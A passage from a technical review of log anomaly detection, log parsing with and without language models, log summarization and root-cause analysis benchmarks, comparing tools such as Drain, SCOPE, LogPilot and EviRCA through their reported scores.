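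| Dataset | Share of anomalies | Average AUC-ROC | Average F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| HDFS | 2.9% | 0.845 | 0.569 |
| BGL | 7.3% | 0.658 | 0.276 |
| Hadoop | 80% | 0.645 | 0.884 |
| LO2Token | 50% | 0.616 | 0.698 |
| Liberty | 37% | 0.571 | 0.661 |
| Thunderbird | 8.3% | 0.538 | 0.329 |
| Spirit | 67% | 0.466 | 0.809 |

The anomaly shares are for the full logs, except for LO2Token, which the researchers balanced. They used only 2 to 3% of Liberty, Spirit and Thunderbird. Spirit has the second-highest F1 in the table, but its AUC-ROC is below chance. Most of Spirit's lines are anomalous, so flagging every line of the full log would give an F1 of 0.80, while a detector that looks for rare lines ranks the normal ones as more suspicious.

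Results varied more between datasets than between detectors, whose average AUC-ROC ranged only from 0.573 for Isolation Forest to 0.662 for the Out-of-Vocabulary Detector. The Out-of-Vocabulary Detector was nearly perfect on some Liberty setups with clean training data, but it failed on LO2Token, a log from a login-token service, because the lines that mark a fault there also appear, less often, in healthy runs. Drain's templates improved detection on some logs and worsened it on others.

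Removing anomalies from the training data helped most, raising the average AUC-ROC from 0.538 to 0.702. Operators can't remove them without labels, but Nyyssölä and colleagues suggest collecting logs while the system is known to be working normally. This takes some effort, though much less than labeling individual lines.

The detectors were also fast. With words as terms, the quickest setup prepared and checked all 4.7 million lines of BGL in under a minute on one desktop computer. That is a rate of over 300 million lines an hour, more than the highest figure for Alibaba's cloud systems.

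Shuffling made almost no difference to these detectors on average: their mean AUC-ROC was 0.625 in time order and 0.617 after shuffling. The researchers found this surprising and ran a supervised decision tree in the same setups. The tree scored perfectly in many setups with or without shuffling, and in the rest it generally did better after shuffling. Leakage therefore inflated scores for the supervised model but not, overall, for the unsupervised ones.

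This is consistent with DeepLog's collapse on time-ordered BGL, because Nyyssölä and colleagues tested no detectors that predict the next event. Unlike DeepLog, a detector that works on words still recognizes most of a reworded line. AUC-ROC also measures only how well a detector ranks items, so it can stay high when new but harmless lines push many healthy items over an alarm threshold. The researchers trained on only 5% of the data they used for every log except the tiny Hadoop dataset, so even after shuffling, a detector had learned from few of the later lines.

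## Log parsing re-tested and handed to language models, 2022 to 2026

Most of the detectors above work on templates, so they depend on a parser, often Drain. Drain had the best average score in the 2019 benchmark. But from 2022 on, researchers scored parsers more strictly and ran them on far larger logs, and they found that Drain got most templates wrong. They also began to use language models for part of the parsing.

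### What 2,000 lines leave out

The 2019 benchmark has 2,000 labeled lines per system. A message that a program prints once in a million lines has about a 0.2% chance of appearing in a sample that size, so the benchmark tested parsers almost entirely on routine messages. *A Large-Scale Evaluation for Log Parsing Techniques* (2023) presented a replacement, Loghub-2.0, which covers 14 of the 16 systems. It averages about 3.6 million labeled lines and 249 templates per system, compared with 82 templates in the earlier benchmark.

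Several groups have also corrected the original labels, but by different rules. One common rule merges two neighboring placeholders into one. *A Story About Cohesion and Separation* (2025) applied the correction rules from four projects to Loghub-2.0, which left five versions of the labels, including the uncorrected one. Beck and colleagues reviewed templates marked wrong in their test and found that many would have passed after this kind of correction. A difference of a few hundredths between two papers' scores may therefore come from the labels.

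### Counting lines and counting templates

The main score of 2019, usually called grouping accuracy, is the share of lines in exactly the right group, so common templates dominate it. Srivastava, Corallo and Rybalko (2025) point out in *A Word is Worth 4-bit* that counting templates instead of lines gives a more balanced picture of rare ones, such as error messages.

The template-level version of grouping accuracy is an F1 score:

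- precision = correctly grouped templates / templates the parser produced
- recall = correctly grouped templates / templates that really occur in the log

A parser that merges "Backup started" and "Backup finished", as Drain did, produces three templates for a log that has four. Two of the three (the copied files and the retry) have the right lines, so precision is 2/3, recall is 2/4, and template-level F1 is 0.57. Grouping accuracy, as calculated earlier, is 0.71. If the job had copied 400 files instead of four, 401 of 403 lines would be in the right group, and grouping accuracy would rise to 0.995. The engineer still couldn't tell whether the backup had finished, and F1 would stay at 0.57.

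Parsing accuracy, unlike those two scores, measures whether the wording of the templates is correct. It is the share of lines that receive exactly the right template, and it has a template-level F1 counterpart. If a parser keeps "started" and "finished" messages apart but treats the 7 in "volume 7" as fixed wording, its groups are all correct but both templates are wrong.

| Result on the backup log | Lines in right group | Templates with right lines (F1) | Lines with exact template | Exact templates (F1) |
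|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Started" and "finished" merged, 4 files | 0.71 | 0.57 | 0.71 | 0.57 |
| The same with 400 files | 0.995 | 0.57 | 0.995 | 0.57 |
| Right groups, but "volume 7" kept | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.71 | 0.50 |

Template-level scores make rare events count, but they still don't account for how much each event matters. A harmless retry gets as much weight as the line confirming that a backup finished.

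### How far Drain fell

Drain's score on the old measure, grouping accuracy, barely fell. In *SCOPE*, Fan, Zhang and colleagues (2026) measured it at 0.825 on Loghub-2.0, compared with about 0.85 on small samples from the same 14 systems. But Drain's template-level F1 was 0.554 for grouping and 0.282 for exact templates. On the Thunderbird log, it put 96% of lines in the right group but had an F1 of only 0.07 for exact templates. On HealthApp, the log of a phone's health app, its grouping accuracy was 0.90 but its template-level F1 for grouping was 0.01, probably because it split some events into very many spurious templates. Brain, a 2023 parser that also works without a language model, had a higher template-level F1 for grouping, 0.718, but reached only 0.348 for exact templates.

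The larger logs explain only part of this. On the 2,000-line samples from the same systems, Beck and colleagues' results for exact templates average 0.34 for Drain and 0.44 for Brain. Most of Drain's templates were already wrong on the small benchmark, but grouping accuracy had not shown this.

### Asking a model once per template

A language model can often infer from the meaning of a line which words vary, but it needs some guidance. Beck and colleagues report that GPT-3.5 could hardly parse logs when researchers only asked it for a template, and that explicit rules in the prompt helped considerably. DivLog, one of the earliest parsers built on a language model, called the model for every line, which would mean more than four million calls for BGL.

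Far fewer calls are necessary if the parser stores the answers. The 50 million lines of Loghub-2.0 come from fewer than 3,500 templates. LILAC, a 2024 parser, introduced a cache for templates, and most later parsers work in much the same way. Wang and Huo (2026), in *Small Is Beautiful*, describe the usual procedure:

1. **Look up the line.** If the line fits a template in the cache, the parser assigns that template without calling the model.
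2. **Choose examples.** If nothing fits, the parser gathers a few examples for the prompt. LILAC uses similar lines that people have labeled. Two later parsers, LogBatcher and LUNAR, use unlabeled lines that resemble the new one but differ in places, so that the model can compare them.
3. **Ask the model.** The model returns a template for the line.
4. **Correct the cache.** The parser compares the new template with similar stored ones. It merges them if they describe the same event and otherwise stores the new one separately.

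On the backup log, such a parser would ideally call the model four times, once each for the start, the first copied file, the retry and the finish. It would still make four calls if the job copied 40,000 files. The model should also distinguish "started" from "finished" as separate events, which Drain can't do by counting matching words.

A wrong template in the cache affects every later line that matches it. If the template is too narrow, such as "Copied file a.db in * ms", a line about another file won't match, so the parser queries the model again and has a chance to merge the two templates. If the template is too broad, such as "Backup * for volume \*", it also matches "Backup finished for volume 7". The parser then never queries the model about that line, and the event can stay hidden for as long as the cache lasts.

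### Grammar first, model second

SCOPE, a parser by Fan and colleagues, is designed to parse most log lines without the language model. It stores each template in a tree twice, once forward from the first word and once backward from the last. If the parser has wrongly treated "eth0" as constant in "eth0 send \* packages", a later line that starts with "eth1" can still match backward from the last word, and the parser corrects the template.

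Before SCOPE merges two similar lines, a small language tool labels each word's part of speech. Verbs, prepositions and conjunctions nearly always belong to the fixed wording, so SCOPE treats lines that differ in a verb as coming from different templates. This rule would separate "started" from "finished" without calling the language model. SCOPE calls the model only when grammar isn't enough to tell whether two lines match. For example, "Active base files" and "Removable base files" are different events, while "Failed password for user oracle" and "Failed password for user ubuntu" are the same event. The prompt tells the model to write a template for each line separately, because models that see both lines together tend to treat any difference as a parameter.

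SCOPE needed 41.7 language model calls per log on average, while LILAC, LogBatcher and LUNAR needed between 258 and 280. When Fan and colleagues ran SCOPE without the model, it still gave 83% of lines exactly the right template, compared with 90% for the full version and 54% for Drain. Much of the improvement over Drain therefore came from better rules, and the rest from the model.

### Parsing with small models

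Companies often can't send their logs to an outside provider, for reasons of privacy, and a large model is expensive to run locally. Wang and Huo designed their parser, EFParser, for models with around 8 billion parameters. Small models make more mistakes, which then get into the cache, so EFParser checks each template before storing it:

- If the template doesn't fit its own log line, for example because the model added a comma, EFParser rebuilds it from the line.
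- If the template may be too narrow, as in "Process apache2 terminated with exit code \*", EFParser asks the model specifically about the suspicious part.
- If the template is too broad, as in "Database connection \*" for a line that says the connection failed, EFParser restores verbs or, when it has no examples to go by, ordinary English words.

The last check matters most to someone looking for a fault, since it can bring back the word "failed", but removing it only lowered parsing accuracy from 0.889 to 0.871. Without the format check, EFParser couldn't finish some of the logs within an hour, because it kept querying the model about lines that never matched the model's answers.

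With the same 8-billion-parameter model, EFParser scored 0.780 for exact templates and LUNAR scored 0.724. EFParser scored slightly lower, at 0.764, with the larger GPT-3.5. Wang and Huo suggest that a stronger model makes fewer mistakes, so the checks more often change a template that was already right.

DeepParse goes further and uses a language model only once, to write masks, after which Drain does the parsing. The model works from a sample of 50 lines, which the program chooses for variety so that common formats don't crowd out rare ones. Shetaia and Kauffman report that DeepParse processes 100 lines in 0.3 seconds, while a 7-billion-parameter model that handles every line takes 29 seconds. DeepParse also always gives identical lines the same template, while repeated calls to a language model may not.

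DeepParse gave 97.6% of lines exactly the right template, but this was on the old 2,000-line samples. For that test, its developers also trained the model separately for each system on 50 lines they had labeled, which an operator wouldn't do. A mask can also hide too much. In one example from the paper, a mask meant for severity levels covers any word of three or more capital letters. On the game server Darkstar, it would have covered "ABORTING", the word whose frequency revealed the fault.

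### VarParser and the case for keeping parameters

*VarParser* (Sun, Jia and colleagues, 2026) criticizes other language-model parsers for concentrating on the fixed wording of log messages and replacing the values with placeholders. Those values often hold the state of the system, which engineers can't see from the templates alone.

VarParser uses the model to label each parameter, for instance as a file path or a chip status, and stores the label with its positions, examples and counts. In BGL, file paths and file names were the most frequent kinds, and error messages were rare. On the backup log, VarParser could list 41, 39, 9120 and 40 together as copy durations, which would make the slow copy obvious. With 40,000 copies, a handful of examples would probably not include the slow one, so the tool would also need to show the largest value to reveal it.

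The named parameters also shorten the prompts. VarParser mainly shows the model single values with their names instead of complete log lines with their templates, since a file path looks much the same in any message. It used 56% fewer tokens (the word pieces by which providers charge) than LILAC. Almost all of the saving came from shorter prompts, because the two made similar numbers of calls. Dividing the reported totals by the tokens per call gives about 235 calls per log for VarParser and 267 for LILAC.

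The argument for keeping parameters is sound, but the evidence for it is weaker. Sun and colleagues show what kinds of values VarParser collects, but they don't show whether those values help engineers or detectors find more faults. Older tools could save the values too, as the 2019 toolkit did in its file of structured lines. VarParser also names them and brings them together across templates.

### Scores and running times

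The table gives average scores on Loghub-2.0. Fan and colleagues measured the first six parsers, and the scores for the other two come from their developers' own papers.

| Parser | Lines in right group | Templates with right lines (F1) | Lines with exact template | Exact templates (F1) | Model calls per log |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drain | 0.825 | 0.554 | 0.535 | 0.282 | 0 |
| Brain | 0.843 | 0.718 | 0.410 | 0.348 | 0 |
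| LILAC | 0.920 | 0.926 | 0.809 | 0.741 | 280 |
| LogBatcher | 0.943 | 0.928 | 0.725 | 0.708 | 258 |
| LUNAR | 0.934 | 0.910 | 0.868 | 0.790 | 269 |
| SCOPE | 0.968 | 0.935 | 0.904 | 0.834 | 42 |
| EFParser, 8-billion model | 0.922 | 0.899 | 0.889 | 0.780 | Not reported |
| VarParser | 0.922 | 0.918 | 0.927 | 0.826 | About 235 |

The gap between Drain and the language-model parsers is large by every measure except the oldest. The ranking of the newer parsers is much less certain, because LUNAR's score for exact templates is 0.790 here but 0.691 in the VarParser paper, and that difference is bigger than the one between SCOPE and EFParser.

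SCOPE took 483 seconds to parse an average log of 3.6 million lines, and Drain took 498. At SCOPE's rate, one server handles about 27 million lines an hour, so Alibaba's 120 million lines an hour would require five servers. SCOPE's language model calls cost about six cents per log. VarParser took about half as long as LILAC, and EFParser was 20% faster than LUNAR.

Drain's speed is an imprecise benchmark, however. Nyyssölä and colleagues cite one study in which Drain needed over 100 minutes for HDFS and another in which it parsed a million lines of the same log in under two minutes. In the tests by Beck and colleagues, LogBatcher parsed the 11.2 million lines of HDFS in 327 seconds and Drain in 1,222. ULP, a 2022 parser without a language model, took 78 seconds but produced poor templates. LogBatcher works on batches, so an operator has to collect lines before parsing them.

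### Re-tests by other researchers

Beck and colleagues reviewed 29 papers on language-model parsers and found that 45% provided no usable code or data. They managed to run seven of the parsers, some after repairs, on the corrected 2,000-line samples. Only LogBatcher and LILAC clearly outperformed the older parsers. With GPT-3.5, LogBatcher averaged 0.76 for exact templates and LILAC 0.72 with four labeled examples, while the other five scored between 0.06 and 0.34. Many parsers scored lower than in their original papers. Beck and colleagues think their repairs were too small to explain the gap but don't rule it out.

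They also added a log not used in earlier benchmarks, 2,000 lines of Linux audit records with eight templates. LogBatcher grouped 27% of the lines correctly and gave none the exact template. LILAC, with four labeled examples, grouped every line correctly and gave 78% the exact template. The older parsers did about as badly as LogBatcher. One possible explanation is that models had seen the public logs in training, though two models could not recite lines from those logs when the researchers asked. The labels also probably follow conventions that a parser can't infer from the log alone, such as where one parameter ends and the next begins. A few examples make those conventions clear, so an operator with a new kind of log would probably do better to label some lines first.

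DeepSeek R1, a larger model built for reasoning, did slightly worse overall than GPT-3.5 in these tests, partly because it didn't keep to the requested output format. Both models are old by the standards of late 2026, so the result is weak evidence of what current models can do.

Drain can still score higher than LILAC at identifying exact templates when a log suits it. On logs from an internal SAP cloud system, Srivastava and colleagues measured an F1 for exact templates of 0.67 for Drain and 0.60 for LILAC, because the parameters in those logs always have the same number of words. However, LILAC parsed 90% of lines exactly right, compared with 56% for Drain. The team's own parser, a neural network with about 314,000 parameters, matched LILAC on the public samples and ran 20 times as fast, after first being trained on 50,000 labeled lines.

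### Does better parsing improve detection?

Parsing accuracy had been a poor guide to how well anomalies were detected in the 2017 test of Drain, and a 2023 study of neural detectors found something similar. One reason is that DeepLog and similar detectors use only template numbers. As Beck and colleagues point out, they therefore need only correct grouping. The template "Backup started for volume 7" works as well as "Backup started for volume \*" if the right lines share a number. Much of the progress from Drain to SCOPE is in the wording of templates, which these detectors don't use.

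Detectors may not need templates at all. In the 672 setups that Nyyssölä and colleagues tested, the average AUC-ROC was 0.656 with plain words and 0.549 with Drain's templates. Splitting lines into words was also faster, averaging 31 seconds per dataset, compared with 104 for parsing. Templates improved detection only on HDFS and LO2Token, where the detectors judged whole sessions. They worsened it on Spirit and Thunderbird, where the detectors judged single lines. A session provides many templates to compare, but a single line has only one, and replacing the line with its template's number removes every word that might have looked unusual. The study used only Drain, so it doesn't show how a more accurate parser would have performed.

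The best evidence that accurate parsing helps anomaly detection comes from Shetaia and Kauffman, who worked with an industry partner. The partner's service modules all write to one file in different formats. Shetaia and Kauffman kept the detector, LogBERT, unchanged and replaced the parser Drain with DeepParse.

| Log | Parser | Lines with exact template | Detection F1 | False alarms per day |
|---|---|---|---|---|
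| Authentication | Drain | 0.89 | 0.912 | 147 |
| Authentication | DeepParse | 0.98 | 0.947 | 96 |
| Configuration | Drain | 0.85 | 0.901 | 211 |
| Configuration | DeepParse | 0.97 | 0.939 | 123 |

Someone checking these alarms opens 139 fewer healthy sequences each day, but still has to open 219. The test covers one detector at one company, and Shetaia and Kauffman labeled the anomalies themselves from incident reports. LogBERT also uses template numbers, so the gain must have come from better grouping, probably because DeepParse created fewer spurious templates that LogBERT would flag as unexpected.

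These results are compatible if, as in the 2017 test, the effect depends on which templates a parser gets wrong. If the parser merges "Backup started" and "Backup finished", a detector that works on counts can still find the missing checksum. But if all the other counts are normal, it can't find a job that started twice and never finished, because the merged template has a count of two, as in a healthy run. On a log with 400 copied files, this parser would still have a grouping accuracy above 0.99.

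## From selected lines to written summaries, 2020 to 2026

Engineers still have to interpret the templates and flagged lines that parsers and detectors produce. In *Summarizing Unstructured Logs in Online Services*, Meng, Zaiter and colleagues (2020) tried to automate part of that work with LogSummary, a tool that shortens a stretch of log to a few brief statements. They knew of no earlier tool that summarized logs in readable form.

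### LogSummary: ranking short statements

LogSummary works in three steps:

1. **Extract.** It turns each line into triples, short statements made up of a subject, a relation and an object. "Interface ae4, changed state to down" becomes (Interface, changed to, down). Simple rules handle pairs like "size=512", and an existing language tool handles free text. LogSummary does this once per template and stores the result, so it processes about 8,550 lines a second, over 200 times as many as the language tools manage when they analyze every line.
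2. **Rank.** It represents each triple as a vector and scores the triples with TextRank, a method for finding the key sentences of a text.
3. **Show.** It prints the highest-scoring triples, five in the main test.

The TextRank score of triple i depends on the scores of all the others:

score(i) = (1 − d) + d × Σⱼ (wⱼᵢ / Σₖ wⱼₖ) × score(j)

Here wⱼᵢ is the similarity between triples j and i, and d is a constant between 0 and 1. A triple scores high if it resembles many other high-scoring triples. This favors the main topics of a log, so an unusual message can easily be left off the list.

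In one example from the paper, a network interface goes down, comes back up and goes down again, and its line protocol goes down too. The top two triples are (Interface, changed to, down) and (Line protocol on Interface, changed to, down). They omit the name of the interface. They also omit its brief recovery, which might have made an engineer suspect a loose cable.

For the main test, Meng and colleagues wrote reference summaries by hand for 100 groups of 20 consecutive lines from each of four public logs. They scored LogSummary against these with ROUGE-1, which measures how many words a summary shares with its reference. LogSummary's F1 averaged 0.741 and ranged from 0.538 to 0.864 across the four logs. The best of three simpler methods, which picks out distinctive keywords, averaged 0.318. LogSummary's output was 1.5 to 4.5% of the size of the original text. But an engineer can read 20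 lines in about a minute and would need a summary only for much longer stretches, such as hours of logs. These scores give little idea of how LogSummary performs at that length.

### Following defects over time

A summary can also cover weeks instead of one incident. Dolga, Zmigrod and colleagues (2023), in *Log Summarisation for Defect Evolution Analysis*, worked with 61 engineers at JPMorgan who look after almost 500 applications. The applications write about 100,000 log lines a day, roughly 1.5% of which concern errors. The researchers' program groups error messages by meaning as they arrive and shows one representative message per group. Engineers can then see when one kind of error disappears and another, such as a connection timeout, appears.

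The program condensed 57,000 error messages from two months into 28 groups. The researchers had no labels to check the groups against, so they scored the grouping by averaging three measures: how compact the groups are, how little the representative messages change between batches, and how steady the number of groups is. Their program scored 0.98, and two older clustering methods scored 0.88 and 0.85.

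None of the three measures checks whether the messages in a group have the same cause. One of the older methods got a perfect score for steadiness because it always made 11 groups. A program that put a new defect into an old group would also get a perfect score, although new defects are what the engineers most need to notice.

### ChatGPT on ten logs

Sridhara, H.G. and Mazumdar (2023) tried ChatGPT on fifteen software engineering tasks weeks after OpenAI released it. For log summarization, they picked ten logs at random from LogSummary's data and compared ChatGPT's summaries with LogSummary's. They judged ChatGPT's better in all ten cases.

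In one example, several log lines record that a component called alt0 has become unavailable. LogSummary's output was "state change". ChatGPT's output was more useful because it included the component's name, its new state, and a note that the cause was unclear from these lines.

The result is still weak evidence. If ChatGPT's summaries were better on only three logs out of four, they would win on all ten logs about 6% of the time. The researchers judged the summaries themselves and gave no criteria for "better", so they may have preferred a fluent sentence to a two-word phrase partly for its fluency. They also did not report whether ChatGPT had left out anything important. Like LogSummary's own test, the comparison used short extracts that ChatGPT could process whole.

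### Group, select, write

Real logs are too long for that. In their review, Ma and colleagues found that language-model summarizers typically follow the same steps:

1. **Group** the lines by time, component, severity or template.
2. **Select** the evidence, such as representative lines, errors and the names of the machines involved.
3. **Write** a short account or a timeline from the selected evidence.

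They conclude that a summary's quality depends heavily on which part of the log the model receives. If a tool selected the backup log's lines by severity, the model would receive only the harmless retry, and even an accurate summary would mention neither of the real problems.

Grouping by template causes a different loss, because the parser's condensed list leaves out the 9120 milliseconds. A model that receives only this list might write "The job copied four files and finished," and neither a better prompt nor a stronger model can recover the number. The tool can easily prevent this by adding the smallest, median and largest value for each placeholder. For the copy times these are 39, 40.5 and 9120, and a model that receives them would be very unlikely to miss the slow copy.

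### Splitting a log into chunks

A tool can avoid selecting lines by splitting the whole log into chunks and having the model summarize each one. The model then merges the summaries into one, in several rounds if there are many. A model with a limit of a million tokens can read about 4 megabytes of ordinary text at once. At that rate, the HDFS log, which is about 1.6 gigabytes, would need nearly 400 chunks.

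*REFLEX* (Mudgal, 2025) describes how a program prepares a log for summarization. The program removes lines that carry little information, such as heartbeats (regular messages confirming that a component is still running), and splits the rest into chunks of a fixed size or at points where the log changes. Removing heartbeats saves a lot of space, but the remaining log no longer shows when they stopped.

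The backup log shows what can go wrong when a tool summarizes chunks separately. Suppose the tool splits the log just before the last line:

- The first chunk runs from "Backup started" to the retry. It contains no checksum line, but that line could still follow in the next chunk.
- The second chunk begins with "Backup finished for volume 7". The checksum line could have been the last one in the previous chunk.

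Even given that healthy runs print a checksum, a model can't determine from either chunk alone that the checksum is missing. Merging the two summaries doesn't help, because summaries leave out routine events. Neither summary mentions a checksum, but summaries of a healthy run might not mention one either.

Overlapping chunks would fix this case but not a job whose lines are spread over many chunks. A safer method is to count starts, checksums and finishes over the whole log with ordinary code, as invariant mining did in 2010, and give the model the counts along with the summaries.

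### LogPilot: one diagnosis per kind of failed request

Jiang, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *LogPilot*, present a tool that divides the log by request instead of by length. It runs at ByteDance's Volcano Engine and starts when monitoring software raises an alert, for example because too many requests to a service are failing. It then works through four stages:

1. **Find the failed requests.** A language model receives the rule that triggered the alert, some sample log lines and a guide to the company's log search language. It writes a small program that finds the matching lines and extracts the identifiers of the requests they belong to. LogPilot runs the program, and the model revises it up to three times if the results don't fit the alert. Engineers have to step in for fewer than 3% of alerts.
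2. **Rebuild each request.** LogPilot collects every line with the same request identifier from all the components that handled the request. It parses the lines with Drain, after first separating them by the place in the code that printed them, and arranges them by time and component.
3. **Cluster the requests.** It groups requests with similar template counts and chooses the most typical request in each group.
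4. **Diagnose and merge.** A model looks for the cause of failure in each chosen request, and another model merges the reports into one, adding advice from the company's troubleshooting documents.

This method also splits a log and merges the results, but each piece is a complete request. The model can therefore detect a missing step, which it often can't do with a fixed-length chunk.

To save space, LogPilot nevertheless keeps only the first occurrence of each event within a request. If the backup job were a request, LogPilot would pass the model only one copy message, "Copied file a.db in 41 ms", and drop the one that recorded the slow copy.

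Clustering can also hide a fault. LogPilot merges groups at a similarity of 0.7, and by its measure the healthy and faulty backup runs have a similarity of 0.88. This matters less than it did for older clustering tools, because LogPilot compares only requests connected to the alert. But if two different faults left similar lines, the model would diagnose only one.

Jiang and colleagues tested LogPilot on 202 alerts collected from four large services in June and July 2025. Two engineers and two doctoral students labeled the causes. The researchers compared LogPilot with three other methods that used the same language model. One gave the model a sample of the log lines. RCACopilot, a tool that also uses troubleshooting documents, received only warnings and errors, because the full logs were too long. RCA Agent had the model write and run code to search the logs.

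The figures are averages over the four services. Semantic similarity compares a summary with the correct one by meaning instead of by shared words. Production engineers scored each summary's usefulness from 0 to 1 after reading the correct cause. The last column is the share of alerts for which the method identified exactly the right faulty components.

| Method | ROUGE-1 | Semantic similarity | Usefulness | Components exactly right |
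|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sampled lines | 0.38 | 0.72 | 0.46 | 0.37 |
| RCACopilot | 0.47 | 0.79 | 0.56 | 0.45 |
| RCA Agent | 0.49 | 0.82 | 0.63 | 0.48 |
| LogPilot | 0.59 | 0.90 | 0.84 | 0.75 |

The paper's headline figure, a 50% gain in usefulness, is relative to RCACopilot. The gain over RCA Agent, the strongest alternative, is about 32%, which is still large. RCACopilot was at a disadvantage because it received no routine lines. Jiang and colleagues found that requests at the company often fail silently, returning an error code while every component logs them at the INFO level. A tool that selects lines by severity finds nothing in such a request.

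Much of LogPilot's advantage probably comes from choosing the right lines. On a sample of 60 alerts, the search programs the model wrote averaged 0.98 out of 1 for quality, compared with 0.73 when the model couldn't revise them. The clustering keeps the cost low because the model doesn't have to diagnose every request. An alert involved 199 requests on average and sometimes more than 3,000, but the model diagnosed only 2.6 on average and never more than 13. A diagnosis took just under a minute and cost about seven cents.

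By the end of July 2025, LogPilot had analyzed more than 3,500 alerts in 12 services. Engineers rated 60.53% of its reports fully correct, 23.68% partly correct and 15.79% wrong. These percentages match 23, 9 and 6 reports out of 38, so they may be based on only a small share of the alerts.

### How a bad summary gets a good score

In the LogPilot test, the model that received only sampled lines had a semantic similarity of 0.72, although it named the right components for just 37% of alerts. Automatic scores can be high for summaries that miss the cause, and the way ROUGE works shows why. ROUGE-1 compares the words of a summary with those of a reference written by a person:

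- precision = shared words / words in the summary
- recall = shared words / words in the reference

F1 is the harmonic mean of precision and recall. Of the two variants, ROUGE-2 counts shared word pairs, and ROUGE-L measures the longest series of words that both texts contain in the same order.

Suppose the reference for the backup log is "Backup of volume 7 finished without a checksum and file c.db copied slowly", which has 13 words. Three possible summaries would score as follows:

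| Summary | Words | Shared with reference | ROUGE-1 F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Backup of volume 7 finished with a checksum and file c.db copied quickly | 13 | 11 | 0.85 |
| Backup of volume 7 finished and file c.db copied | 9 | 9 | 0.82 |
| Nothing verified the copy; reading c.db took nine seconds | 9 | 1 | 0.09 |

The first summary is wrong about both problems but scores highest. The second omits both but scores above LogSummary's average of 0.741. The third describes both correctly in different words and scores close to zero.

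Comparing meanings would raise the third summary's score but might not lower the first summary's much. LogAnomaly had pointed out that word vectors for opposites such as "up" and "down" can be nearly the same. The vectors for "with a checksum" and "without a checksum" may also be similar.

LogEval, a benchmark covering several log tasks, scores summaries by ROUGE and by measures of correctness such as accuracy and F1. Ma and colleagues note that ROUGE measures only part of what makes a summary useful during an incident.

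Another approach is to have a second language model read the log and grade the summary. Such a judge needs no reference summary and could check every statement against the log. Mudgal presents REFLEX as a judge of this kind, but the scores in the paper do require a reference, because they are calculated by turning the summary and the reference into vectors and measuring how similar they are. Mudgal describes these references in one place as written by people and in another as the output of LogSummary.

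Mudgal reports that REFLEX agrees strongly with human judgment but gives no figures. An example in the paper casts doubt on this claim. In the log, a database connection timed out after 30 seconds and the system retried. GPT-4's summary mentioned the database and the retry, while Flan-T5, a much smaller model, produced only "Timed out after 30 seconds". Yet Flan-T5 scored higher than GPT-4 on three of the six logs tested. Mudgal acknowledges that this kind of comparison can blur differences between error codes, which may be the most important part of a summary.

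A real language-model judge would avoid some of these problems. But it would have to process the same long log as the summarizer, in chunks or after selecting some lines, and could miss the same absent line.

### Finding the cause in raw telemetry

Researchers can avoid grading text by checking only whether the model found the cause of a failure. Microsoft's *OpenRCA* (2025) is a benchmark of 335 failures in three systems: a bank's, a telecom company's and an online shop's. It includes 68 gigabytes of logs, metrics (regular measurements such as memory use) and traces (records of how a request passed from one component to the next).

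The model receives half an hour of telemetry and has to name the faulty component, the reason for the failure, the time it began, or some combination of these. An answer counts as correct only if every requested part is right. The telecom system has no logs, so the benchmark only partly tests log reading. It is also easier than real diagnosis in that the model doesn't have to find the right half hour.

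In January 2025, the best score was 11.3%, which Claude 3.5 Sonnet reached by writing and running code to search the data. LLM Stats' *OpenRCA Leaderboard* lists the later Claude Opus 4.6 at 34.9%. The system that Wang, Qin and colleagues (2026) describe in *EviRCA* reached 40.6% and 43.9% with two different models in September 2026, the highest scores cited here. Earlier methods reached at most 15.2% with the same models.

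EviRCA uses ordinary code to examine the raw data before any of it reaches the model. The code compares each measurement with its normal range for the day and looks for slow or failed calls in the traces and bursts of telltale messages in the logs. For instance, a surge of messages about garbage collection (a program freeing up memory) suggests that memory is running out. The code writes each finding on an "evidence card" with the component, the time the problem began and the possible causes. The model then chooses among these causes and can request more detail, including sample log lines. EviRCA used 15 to 26 times fewer tokens than the earlier methods.

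EviRCA needs someone to supply information about each system, such as how its components are connected and which kinds of problem suggest which cause. Results for RCAFlow, a system that follows troubleshooting documents, show how much such knowledge matters. Across the three businesses combined, RCAFlow solved about 39% of the cases with its knowledge base and 12% without it, according to scores cited by Gopal and Krishnan (2026) in *How Far Can Root Cause Analysis Go on Real-World Telemetry Data?*

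Gopal and Krishnan then tested the effect of knowledge directly. The half hour of telemetry for each failure came to about 2 gigabytes, so they had a program extract the unusual measurements beforehand and gave the same evidence to GPT-5.2 in every version of the test. Only the accompanying rules for telling faults apart varied. The online shop runs in two separate deployments. The researchers had a model derive rules from diagnosed failures in one of them and tested the rules on the other:

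| Rules given to the model | Cases solved |
|---|---|
| None | 14.1% |
| Written from the fault names and the list of measurements | 19.2% |
| Written with an AI assistant from examples | 24.4% |
| Derived from diagnosed failures in the other deployment | 35.9% |

The difference between the first and last rows is 17 cases out of 78. An operator with good records of past failures could probably get a similar benefit. But the two deployments share the same structure and kinds of fault, so the result doesn't show that rules from one system would help with a different one.

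General advice on how to investigate didn't help. When the researchers removed a five-step procedure from the prompt, the model solved 22 cases without rules instead of 11, though the difference could be due to chance. One step was to prefer the earliest anomaly, and removing that preference alone gave a net gain of eight cases. The earliest unusual measurement in a window often has nothing to do with the failure, much like the harmless retry in the backup log.

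Models also have room for improvement on other benchmarks. In Artificial Analysis and IBM's *ITBench-AA* (2026), they diagnose incidents in Kubernetes, a widely used system for running software on many machines. The leading models of May 2026 scored below 50%. Newer models may well do better, but an overall score is a poor guide for choosing a tool. *Pooled Leaderboards Hide System-Specific Winners* (Hu, Liu and Fu, 2026) examines three families of benchmarks covering 11 systems and warns engineers against assuming that the method with the best overall score will be best for their own system.

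Several studies have also looked at why models fail. Wang and colleagues found that the main difficulty was judging the evidence EviRCA had extracted, more than finding it. *Cloud-OpsBench* (2026) describes agents that retrieved useful evidence and then misread it or gave it too little weight. *Stalled, Biased, and Confused* (2026) catalogs errors in openly available models, including claims that an event caused an earlier one.

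Selection still matters despite these findings. Judgment can be the main difficulty for EviRCA's model because the code that runs before it has already done most of the searching. A correct answer can also come from a poor investigation. In some runs that *Cloud-OpsBench* examined, the agent named the right component and cause but scored zero for collecting the evidence. An engineer who received that diagnosis would have no log lines to check it against.

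## What happened when engineers used the tools

A tool can find the right log lines and still not help, for example if engineers ignore it or take longer to check its output than to read the log. Studies with engineers have examined how much time the tools save, how satisfied users are, and whether they reach the correct diagnosis. A tool may do well on one of these measures and badly on another, and evidence is most limited on whether users reach the correct diagnosis.

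### How engineers work without these tools

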